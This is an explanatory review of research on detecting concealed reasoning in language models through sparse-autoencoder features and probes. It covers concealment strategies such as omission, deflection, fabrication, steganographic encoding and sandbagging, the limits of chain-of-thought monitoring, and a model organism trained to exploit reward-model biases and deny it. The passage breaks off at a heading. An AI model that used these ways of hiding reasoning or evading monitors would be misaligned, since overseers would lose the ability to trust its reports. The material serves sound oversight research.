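# Internal features that mark concealed reasoning in language models, and whether they carry over from one way of concealing to another

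## What concealed reasoning is and how a model's internal features are read

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of them write a chain of thought before they answer, a passage, sometimes thousands of words long, that works through the problem. Developers and outside evaluators read these passages, often with the help of a second model, to check how the model reached its answer. This check is reliable only to the extent that the text matches the model's underlying computation.

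Concealed reasoning is reasoning or knowledge that shapes a model's output but that the model's text omits, disguises or encodes. Reading the text may not reveal it, so researchers have begun to examine the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each step. They hope to find features, which are recurring patterns in those numbers, that are active when a model conceals something and inactive otherwise. A model can conceal reasoning in several ways, and a feature that marks one may not mark another.

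### Concealment, error and unwritten steps

A model can give a false answer without concealing anything, as when it gives the wrong year for a treaty because its training left it with no better information. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, place such hallucinations at the low end of a scale of goal-directedness. They call this end behavioural deception, meaning misleading output that arises as a side effect of training. The high end is strategic deception, in which a system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Their example is a chatbot's claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The claim could come from missing information, from training that rewarded agreement with users, or from an objective such as keeping the user engaged, and nobody can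 tell which from the claim alone.

A model can also leave reasoning unwritten without misleading anyone. To name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, a model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers to California, and it can do so without writing down these steps. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that features for the Lakers and for California were active inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as it handled this prompt. Unwritten steps count as concealed only when the text misleads a reader about what drove the output, either by giving other reasons or by leaving out something the reader asked for or would need to judge the answer.

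There is no sharp border between concealed reasoning and rationalisation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts a chain of thought that does part of the computation with a rationalisation, a plausible argument that the model writes after it has settled on an answer. A rationalisation may happen to match the real grounds for the answer. When it does not, it misleads the reader, whether or not anything in the network resembles an aim to mislead.

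### Strategies of concealment

The simplest way for a model to conceal its reasoning is omission. For example, a model switches its answer to A because a quiz question says a Stanford professor favours A, but its reasoning never mentions the professor. In deflection, the model answers a direct question with something else. When a user asks whether training gave it a hidden goal, it thanks the user for a thoughtful question and describes itself as a helpful assistant. In fabrication, the model supplies false content. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks what increases cancer risk, and a hint points to a wrong option, fish. The model writes a long explanation of why fish is the right answer.

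A model that encodes its reasoning still writes it out, but in a form that a monitor does not recognise. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), a model had to track a coin through a series of flips while a simple text filter penalised certain strings in its reasoning. It learned to write "R" and "L" instead of "Heads" and "Tails". Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, hides an ability. For example, a model deliberately fails chemistry problems that it can solve, so that evaluators rate it as less capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes do this when prompted. It had no evidence then of models attempting it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to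 evade control?* (2026).

These strategies overlap. The argument for fish, for example, is a fabrication that also omits the hint. Researchers have studied the strategies very unevenly. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on what they call pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. Anyone who builds a detector from existing benchmarks will therefore train it mostly on outright falsehoods.

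### Why the written chain of thought is not enough

In the best-known measurement of omission, from 2025, Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, with hints about the answer in the prompts. After checking that a model had used a hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. Averaged over all types of hint, the rate of mention was 25% for Claude and 39% for R1. When the prompt gave the answer along with a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

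When the researchers trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, so that it would make more use of its reasoning, faithfulness rose and then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

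Multiple-choice quizzes with planted hints are an artificial setting, as Anthropic acknowledged, and these questions were easy enough for a model to answer without its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Planning an elaborate sabotage should take much more computation than picking up a hint, which takes very little. This is a good reason to keep reading chains of thought, but a reader may still not understand them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes cases in which monitoring failed even though the model demonstrably needed the text to reach its answer.

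The outlook for monitoring chains of thought has since worsened. In March 2026, OpenAI still reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told about the monitoring. By November, OpenAI researchers expected models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published that December, reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the institute's tests, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models solve harder problems without written steps and are better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to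 hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

A model's internal numbers may contain information that its chain of thought leaves out. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews a finding that researchers could decode a model's final answer from these numbers well before a monitor reading the chain of thought could detect that answer.

### Activations and layers

A language model is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. The running total passed from layer to layer is the residual stream, and most studies of concealment use activations from it.

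The choice of layer affects what a researcher can find, so failing to find a feature in one layer is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Templeton and colleagues studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract concepts there. For some prompts they found no informative intermediate steps in that layer, and they suspected that the relevant computation happened in earlier or later ones.

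Individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers. They also assume that a network can hold far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other, an idea called superposition. If superposition is right, an activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, and the task is to work out which ones.

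### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. It takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

Here W_e is a matrix with one row per feature, b_e is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Most entries of z come out as zero, and the others are the active features. A second step then rebuilds the activation from them:

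x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature, and b_d is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The squared error favors accurate rebuilding. The penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, favors using few features, each weakly. Templeton and colleagues multiply each z_i in the penalty by the length of its feature's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty simply by making strengths tiny and directions long.

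A toy case with two dimensions and three features shows the trade-off. Let the feature directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), use the same three vectors as the rows of W_e, and set b_e = (−5, −5, −0.1), b_d = 0 and λ = 0.1. For the activation x = (3, 4), the product W_e x is (3, 4, 5). Adding b_e gives (−2, −1, 4.9), and ReLU turns this into z = (0, 0, 4.9), so only the third feature is active. The rebuilt activation is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92), which misses x by (0.06, 0.08). The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.49, so the loss is 0.50. An SAE that used the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, would rebuild x perfectly but have a higher loss, because its penalty would be 0.70. The loss is therefore lower when this activation is described with one feature instead of two. With only the third feature active, the loss is lowest at a strength slightly below the true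 value of 5, a known side effect called shrinkage.

Anthropic's team trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of features were dead, meaning they were never active across a sample of ten million tokens. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. A model may therefore represent some kind of concealment even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

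### Labels and contrasts

An SAE produces numbered features without names. To name them, researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have a language model write a short description of what the texts share, called an autolabel. Such descriptions can be partly checked. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score roughly 1,000 activations for each of several features against the proposed description. Strong activations matched the description well, and weak ones less so. They had more trouble testing the converse, whether a feature is reliably active whenever its concept is present. An autolabel therefore records a correlation between a feature and a kind of text, mostly for the feature's strongest activations. The feature may be responding to a surface cue, such as a stock phrase, that is common in those texts.

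With millions of features, researchers also need a way to find the relevant ones. Contrastive selection starts from two sets of texts, such as replies in which a model hides a fact and replies in which it states the fact openly. For each feature, the researcher subtracts the average activation on the candid set from the average on the concealing set, then keeps the features with the largest differences. The Claude 3 Sonnet team used a simpler version, keeping features that were active on every one of a few "positive" prompts and inactive on "negative" ones. A researcher can also compute the difference separately for each concealment strategy and put the results in a grid.

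This evidence is also correlational, and its quality depends on how closely the two sets match in everything except concealment. If concealing replies are longer, more polite or more often about money, then features for length, politeness and money will be selected too. Other irrelevant features will be selected by chance. Among a million features, a statistical test that wrongly selects one irrelevant feature in a thousand will select about a thousand of them, so each selected feature needs to be tested again on texts that weren't used to choose it.

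### Probes and AUC

A linear probe doesn't need an SAE's dictionary of features. The researcher labels a set of activations as deceptive or honest, then fits a direction w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b is high for the deceptive ones and low for the honest ones. One way to get the direction that takes little compute is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Unlike an SAE, which learns its features without labels, a probe is fitted to the labels and will use whatever separates the labelled examples, including accidental differences in wording.

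Templeton and colleagues compared the two approaches in a few case studies, building probes by subtraction from the same few prompts they had used to find features. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them most, and in most cases adding a probe direction to the running model did not change its behaviour as expected. They limited this result to probes made from very few examples, so it does not cover probes made from thousands of labelled examples. Detection alone also does not require a readable direction.

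The usual measure of detection is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest replies above deceptive ones, which can happen when someone applies a probe to a kind of deception it was not trained on.

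A high AUC shows that a detector works on the test examples, but not what it responds to. It can also overstate how useful a detector is for rare events. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, a detector that catches 90% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will raise about 55 false alarms for every real case it catches.

### Steering

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's output by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it, and observing how the output changes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers did this by clamping features, or holding them at a chosen strength. When they clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

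A change of this kind is evidence that the feature has a causal effect, which labels, contrasts and AUC cannot provide. However, steering at several times the normal maximum only shows what a direction can do to the model, and a model that conceals something in an ordinary run might never use that direction. Removing the feature during a natural case of concealment, and seeing whether the concealment stops, is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. The most active features are also not necessarily the ones that most affect the answer. In the Kobe Bryant example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most, and the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation. Templeton and colleagues describe this example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it is still a good reason not to treat a list of active features as an account of the model's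 reasoning.

### The deception features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the hope that features could expose a deceiving model comes from this same work. Among the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers found ones for influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and secrecy or discreetness. Activating some of these features changed the model's behavior. When the researchers clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation and let the model reason in a scratchpad, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

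The texts that activated these features most were about other people's deceptions, such as film dialogue about waiting for the right moment to take revenge, or complaints about companies that win over users and then introduce advertisements. Templeton and colleagues noted that a model trained on a great deal of human writing would be expected to represent such things. They cautioned that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and that both differ from actually lying. Finding a secrecy feature did not show that it is active when the model itself deceives someone. They thought that when these features activate was a more interesting question, and largely left it to later work.

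"Scaling Monosemanticity" examines one false statement by the model itself. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet replied that it had done so, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in the conversation. Just before the reply, a feature stood out whose label described internal conflicts and dilemmas but did not mention secrecy or lies. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum activation led the model to repeat the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

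## How a heatmap split by concealment strategy is built and read

A feature that is active whenever a model conceals something would be much more useful to a monitor than one that is active only when the model changes the subject. A strategy-stratified heatmap helps distinguish the two. It has a row for each feature and a column for each concealment strategy, and the colour of each cell shows how much more active the feature is in responses that use that strategy than in candid ones. An analysis that pools all the concealing responses gives only one number per feature, so two very different features can get the same number.

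### Building the grid

The researcher first collects matched pairs of responses for each strategy. Both responses in a pair answer the same question, and ideally the only difference is that one conceals something. For omission, the model uses a hint in both responses but mentions it in only one. For encoding, it tracks the same coin flips in plain words in one response and in a private code in the other.

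The subject matter should also be the same in every column. Shi and colleagues classify deception by subject as well as by strategy, with subjects such as facts about the world, future commitments, and the system's own objectives. If all the deflection examples concerned hidden objectives and all the fabrication examples concerned medicine, a difference between those two columns could come from the subject rather than the strategy. Using the same questions for every strategy, where the strategies allow it, avoids this problem.

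The next step is to check that each response uses the intended strategy. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which separates omission from fabrication, used GPT-4.1 Mini as a judge. In a check on a sample, yes-or-no ratings agreed 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. Errors at this rate matter because mislabelling concealing responses as candid, or the reverse, pulls a cell towards zero, and confusing two strategies makes their columns look more alike than they are.

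Next, the researcher divides the pairs for each strategy into a selection part and a held-out part. All responses to the same question go into the same part, because otherwise near-copies would end up on both sides. The researcher runs the selection part through the model and the SAE, averages each feature's strength over the tokens of each response, and uses contrastive selection to keep perhaps fifty features. The cells of the heatmap then come only from the held-out part. Each one shows a standardised difference:

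d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

Here m₁ is the feature's average over the concealing responses, m₀ is its average over the candid ones, and s is the typical spread within a group (the square root of the average of the two variances). A value of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

Dividing by the spread matters because features have very different natural scales. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a post by the independent researcher James Hoffend, lists one feature with a raw difference of 0.0398 and a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and another with a raw difference of 0.0122 and a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰. With 3,573 responses on each side, these p-values correspond to standardised differences of about 0.15 and 0.27, so the feature with the smaller raw difference has the larger standardised difference.

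### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show standardised differences for three features and four strategies.

| Feature | Omission | Deflection | Fabrication | Encoding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Feature A marks only deflection, while feature B is general and is slightly more active in all four concealment strategies. Because the two have the same average, a pooled analysis would rank them equally, assuming that each strategy contributes the same number of examples with the same spread.

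Feature C is more active than usual when the model omits something and less active than usual when it deflects. These differences average to zero, so a pooled analysis would miss the feature. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) ranks features by how much their average over a whole dataset changes between truthful and deceptive instructions, which would put C near the bottom. Features do change sign in practice. In Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, one feature has a difference of −0.037 at one stage of a model's training and +0.017 at the next, though the columns there are training stages, not strategies.

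A feature can respond to several concealment strategies and still be a weak detector. If a feature's values follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a standardised difference of d corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For feature B this gives AUCs between 0.58 and 0.64, which is too weak for a detector on its own. Feature A reaches 0.87 on deflection. Feature C reaches 0.74 on omission but only 0.29 on deflection, where its values tend to be lower in the concealed group. These conversions are approximate because sparse features are often zero.

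### Selecting on one strategy and testing on the others

So far, the researcher has had examples of every strategy when selecting features, but a monitor in use may encounter a strategy it has no examples of. To simulate this, a stricter version of the heatmap uses features selected on a single strategy. The researcher fixes the direction in which each feature counts as a sign of concealment, then tests the features on each of the other strategies without further adjustment. Each row now represents the strategy used for selection. The diagonal cells show how well the features work on held-out examples of that same strategy, and they are the baseline for the other cells.

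Applied to the invented features, with one feature selected per row, the result is as follows.

| Selected on | Best feature | Omission | Deflection | Fabrication | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | C | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deflection | A | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Fabrication | B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Encoding | B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The model has a general feature for concealment, but a narrower feature is stronger on omission and deflection. Someone who started from either of those strategies would find no transfer and might conclude that the general feature doesn't exist.

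*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid showing how well linear probes trained on one kind of truth or lying work on the others. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logical inferences or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. Their AUC was only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying: telling users what they want to hear, and making true statements after a request to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on the second kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below the chance level of 0.5. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one, so failure to transfer between pairs does not rule out a shared direction. Because the joint probe had seen examples of every kind, however, its success does not show that it would catch a new one.

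A compromise is to leave out one strategy at a time. The researcher selects features that have the same sign on three strategies, ranks them by their weakest cell, and tests them on the fourth. In the example, this would pick feature B whichever strategy was left out.

The stricter design needs the same model in every column, which is not always possible with existing data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on lies that a model was told to tell, then tests the probes, without retraining, on lies from three other settings. Of the models it studies, only Llama has examples in all four settings.

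### How much of a cell is noise

Each average in a cell has a sampling variance of s²/n, where n is the number of responses on each side. The difference between two independent averages has a variance of 2s²/n. Dividing that difference by s gives the standardised difference, which has a standard error of about √(2/n) when it is small. The standard error is 0.26 for n = 30 and 0.10 for n = 200. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

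With 30 examples a side, feature B's omission cell, 0.4, has an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9, and none of B's four cells is clearly different from zero. B's average over the four columns is more certain, with a standard error of 0.13, so B would look like a real feature, but it would still be unproven that it holds for each strategy. With 200 examples a side, even B's weakest cell, 0.3, is three standard errors from zero. Feature A's 1.6 and both of C's large cells are clearly different from zero even with 30 examples a side.

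Claiming that a feature works better for one strategy than another requires comparing two cells. The standard error of that comparison is √2 times that of a single cell, or 0.37 for n = 30 and 0.14 for n = 200. At either size, the gap between B's 0.5 for deflection and 0.3 for encoding would be weak evidence of a real difference.

Closely matching the two responses in each pair reduces the noise. If a feature's values in the two responses have a correlation of r, the standard error falls to about √(2(1 − r)/n), which is 0.18 for r = 0.5 and n = 30. Researchers need to use a paired test to benefit from this. Hoffend used independent tests on paired data, which he acknowledges is the less appropriate choice.

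### Tens of thousands of tests

SAE dictionaries often have 65,536 features, and testing each one independently at p = 0.001 would produce about 66 findings by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall risk of a false finding, usually 5%, by the number of tests, so the threshold for each feature becomes 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

Hoffend reports that 43 features pass this threshold, although one he lists, with p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, misses it. Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001, fewer than the 66 expected by chance, probably because many features were never active in these responses and so could not differ between the groups. Most of the 54 also pass the far stricter threshold, so chance is a poor explanation for them.

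After the correction, a feature passes in a single column only if its standardised difference is at least 1.3 with 30 examples a side, or about 0.5 with 200. Feature A would pass in the deflection column at either size. Feature B would fall short in at least three of its four columns even with 200 examples, although it would pass easily if the researcher pooled all four. Selecting column by column at this threshold therefore favours narrow features, while pooled selection misses features like C. A sensible researcher would do both and then retest every selected feature on the held-out data. If 66 chance findings are retested on new data at p = 0.001, the expected number that pass is 0.07.

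### Patterns that come from the method

Skipping the held-out data inflates the numbers somewhat and can also create either of the patterns that the heatmap is supposed to distinguish. Suppose that all 65,536 features are pure noise, with 30 examples on each side. The largest difference in the deflection column will be about 1.1 by chance. If the researcher selects that feature and displays it on the same data, its row will have a bright cell for deflection and cells scattered around zero elsewhere, much like feature A. If the researcher instead selects the feature with the highest average across all four columns, that average will be about 0.55, and the row will look much like feature B. On new data, the cells in both rows would scatter around zero.

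Published work sometimes selects features and tests them on the same examples. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, picked the ten secrecy features that occurred most often in 100 prompts, then measured the effect of steering them on the same prompts.

Colours can mislead even when the numbers are right, because some plotting tools scale each row separately and give its largest cell the brightest colour. A feature with differences of 0.08, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 would then look the same as feature B, whose differences are five times as large. The remedy is to use one colour scale for the whole grid, centred on zero, and to print each cell's value and standard error.

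### Topic, length and wording

Held-out data offer no protection against differences in topic, length or wording, because these are present in both parts of the data.

Honest text on the same subject controls for topic. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) includes a two-group heatmap from an insider-trading test, and the features that differed most included ones for financial transactions and securities regulation. Honest responses about lawful trades would show whether such features respond to anything beyond the subject. For a feature labelled as secrecy, the control text should be about secrecy, such as an accurate account of how a company hid its losses. If the feature is as active on that text as it is when the model itself conceals something, it marks a topic.

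An unrelated task can serve as a further control. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the 100 SAE features most associated with sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) with the 100 most associated with "lying" (here, the contrast between false and true statements). In Llama 3.1 8B, the two lists shared 41 features, where chance would give about 0.15. But the top 100 features for telling positive film reviews from negative ones shared 24 with the sycophancy list and 32 with the lying list, so much of the overlap may reflect judging statements in general. A heatmap should therefore have an extra column for a task without concealment, because comparing a row only with chance is too easy a test.

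Length can differ both within and between columns. A fabricated argument may run to several paragraphs, while some deception datasets have single-letter answers. Researchers can match responses by length, cut them to the same number of tokens, or pad the shorter ones. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) measured deception by how much of a model's activations lay outside their eight strongest directions, which tends to rise with the length of the text. Padding the honest prompts raised their average score from 0.160 to 0.179, but the lies averaged 0.238, and the lie still scored higher for each of the 20 facts, so length explained only part of the gap. However, the padding was the word "Note:" repeated, so the padded prompts also differed in wording.

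The same work shows how prompt wording can produce high scores in every cell of a heatmap. Nyoma trained probes on lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts in each subject, and tested each probe on the other two subjects. All six transfer cells had an AUC of 1.000. But all the prompts for lies opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma points out that the probes may have learned to recognise the invitation. Training probes on one way of eliciting lies and testing them on another would settle this, but he left that to later work.

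Giving both kinds of response the same prompt is a direct control for wording. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as themselves and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then placed the true and false answers under the same flat-earther prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly under this condition. The drawback of this control is that the true answers now appear in a context where the model would not normally have written them.

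They also built three test sets in which truth and a suspected cue point in opposite directions. The cues were obedience to instructions, how likely the model found the answer, and agreement with a character's beliefs. In the obedience set, one prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience will rate the wrong answer as the honest one. Each of the eight probes failed at least one set. The same approach would work for a heatmap, with an added column of candid responses that are long, evasive in tone or written in an unusual notation.

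### Published grids

A search of published work up to early December 2026 found no heatmap with individual sparse features as rows and concealment strategies as columns. The heatmaps by DeLeeuw and colleagues compare only two groups of responses, and Hoffend follows four features across three stages of training rather than across concealment strategies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 kinds of deception, but the rows of its heatmap are linear probes rather than individual features.

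Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report the nearest published result in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They passed activations from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B through an SAE with 131,072 features and trained probes on the feature strengths. The training data included a mixture of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They then tested the probes on four sets of lies. In the first, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself. In the second, it denies knowing a user's gender, which it has been told to keep secret. In the third, it picks wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, and in the fourth, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous. The table gives AUCs.

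| Probe | False claim about itself | Secret gender | Wrong choices | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on ordinary activations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Linear, on SAE features | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the same set of lies, on SAE features | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The probes in the last row used activations taken after a follow-up question asking whether the response was deceptive, so familiar training data was not their only advantage. Even so, the gap suggests that the SAE features contain information about these lies that a probe trained on other lies does not use. Switching from ordinary activations to sparse features did not improve transfer.

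A probe combines all 131,072 features into one score, so these rows cannot show whether any single feature is general. The columns also differ in topic and answer format. The score of 0.31 for denied knowledge might mean that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to the training lies, as Moustafa and colleagues suggest. But all the questions in that set are about hazardous tasks, and the score may reflect that topic.

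They did compare strategies directly in a separate experiment, training linear probes on fabrication, omission or exaggeration alone. About two-thirds of the way through the network, training on fabrication worked best for detecting the model's false claims about itself, while training on omission worked best for both harmful-context sets. The full mixture was never the best. They ran this comparison only on ordinary activations, without significance tests, and have not repeated it with sparse features.

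## A model trained to hide its objective

To find out whether a feature marks concealment, researchers need cases where they know a model is concealing something. They can create these with a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a known fault. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one that has since become a common test case. Developers often train chatbots to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement. The objective of Anthropic's organism is to get high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their mistakes, and it denies having this objective when asked.

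### The original model and the blind audits

The researchers invented 52 biases, or mistakes that a reward model might make. One is that reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models have these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the belief that reward models reward them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective. By default it readily admitted this, so they also trained it never to give the reason for its behaviour. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour.

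Four teams that knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to training data found the objective, and the one without access did not. In the fastest success, one researcher relied on a sparse autoencoder and found the objective in 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on training documents about reward-model biases.

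Anthropic then searched the training data for passages similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model's activations, and this worked as well as the SAE. So although the SAE seemed to reveal something the model was hiding, the feature may have been active only because the sentence and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems.

A second test is harder to explain in this way. While the model was writing a recipe with unwanted chocolate, features for reward-model biases were active alongside features for cooking. Searching with the recipe as the query returned only other recipes. The researchers also switched the bias features on and off, and showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate. This is causal evidence about the exploitation, but not about the denials. Anthropic concluded that it could not yet tell whether interpretability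 helps audits in practice.

In July 2025 Anthropic had AI agents repeat the audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were the key to success. The researchers had used this same audit to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

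### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data. They first trained it on documents describing the 52 biases. They then trained it to exploit those biases using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Finally, they used DPO again for denial training, in which the preferred answers concealed the objective and the rejected ones admitted it.

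The researchers tested the model after each stage by having an AI interrogator hold 100 conversations with it. After the first two stages, the interrogator was effective at getting the model to reveal its objective. After denial training, the model almost never revealed it. In one example, a user asked the model why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds. Before denial training, the model attributed this to a bias in reward models. Afterwards, it called the odds format "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

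Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the finished model with a public SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama. One feature, number 30277, was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it recommended a film for no reason or added needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents from the first stage. In the original Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on that model would not have linked it to reward models. The feature marks exploitation rather than concealment, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

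In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to hide various behaviours and had an AI investigator audit them with different tools. Features from the Goodfire SAE gave little benefit overall. They raised the investigator's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, but the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with a tool that tried many openings for the model's replies without looking inside the network. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE turned up a relevant feature about the format of programming problems, but the investigator failed to work out what it meant.

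### What the replication conceals

The replication may not have a general objective. The second training stage made it exploit the five held-out biases more often. But when Sheshadri and colleagues revealed a new preference in a news article, the model was only slightly more likely to follow that preference if the article attributed it to reward models instead of someone else, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the Claude version, this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training.

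Hoffend ran a similar test with 2,250 responses. The model followed stated preferences 80.0% of the time when the prompt attributed them to reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because he had no comparison group without a stated preference and he scored responses crudely, such as by counting any response with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. Many responses may have passed because of how the model normally writes.

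The model's own reports don't settle the matter. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small trained component that makes models describe behaviours they have learned. Across 100 questions, the replication's answers revealed 16 of its 52 behaviours with this component and two without it. It never stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the model's answers about itself are unreliable and that it may be unable to report its objective.

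Before denial training, the model gave reward-model biases as the reason for its behaviour, so the network contained that information at the time. Its later denials are clearly trained deflection, but it is less clear that the model was protecting a goal.

### Forty-three features

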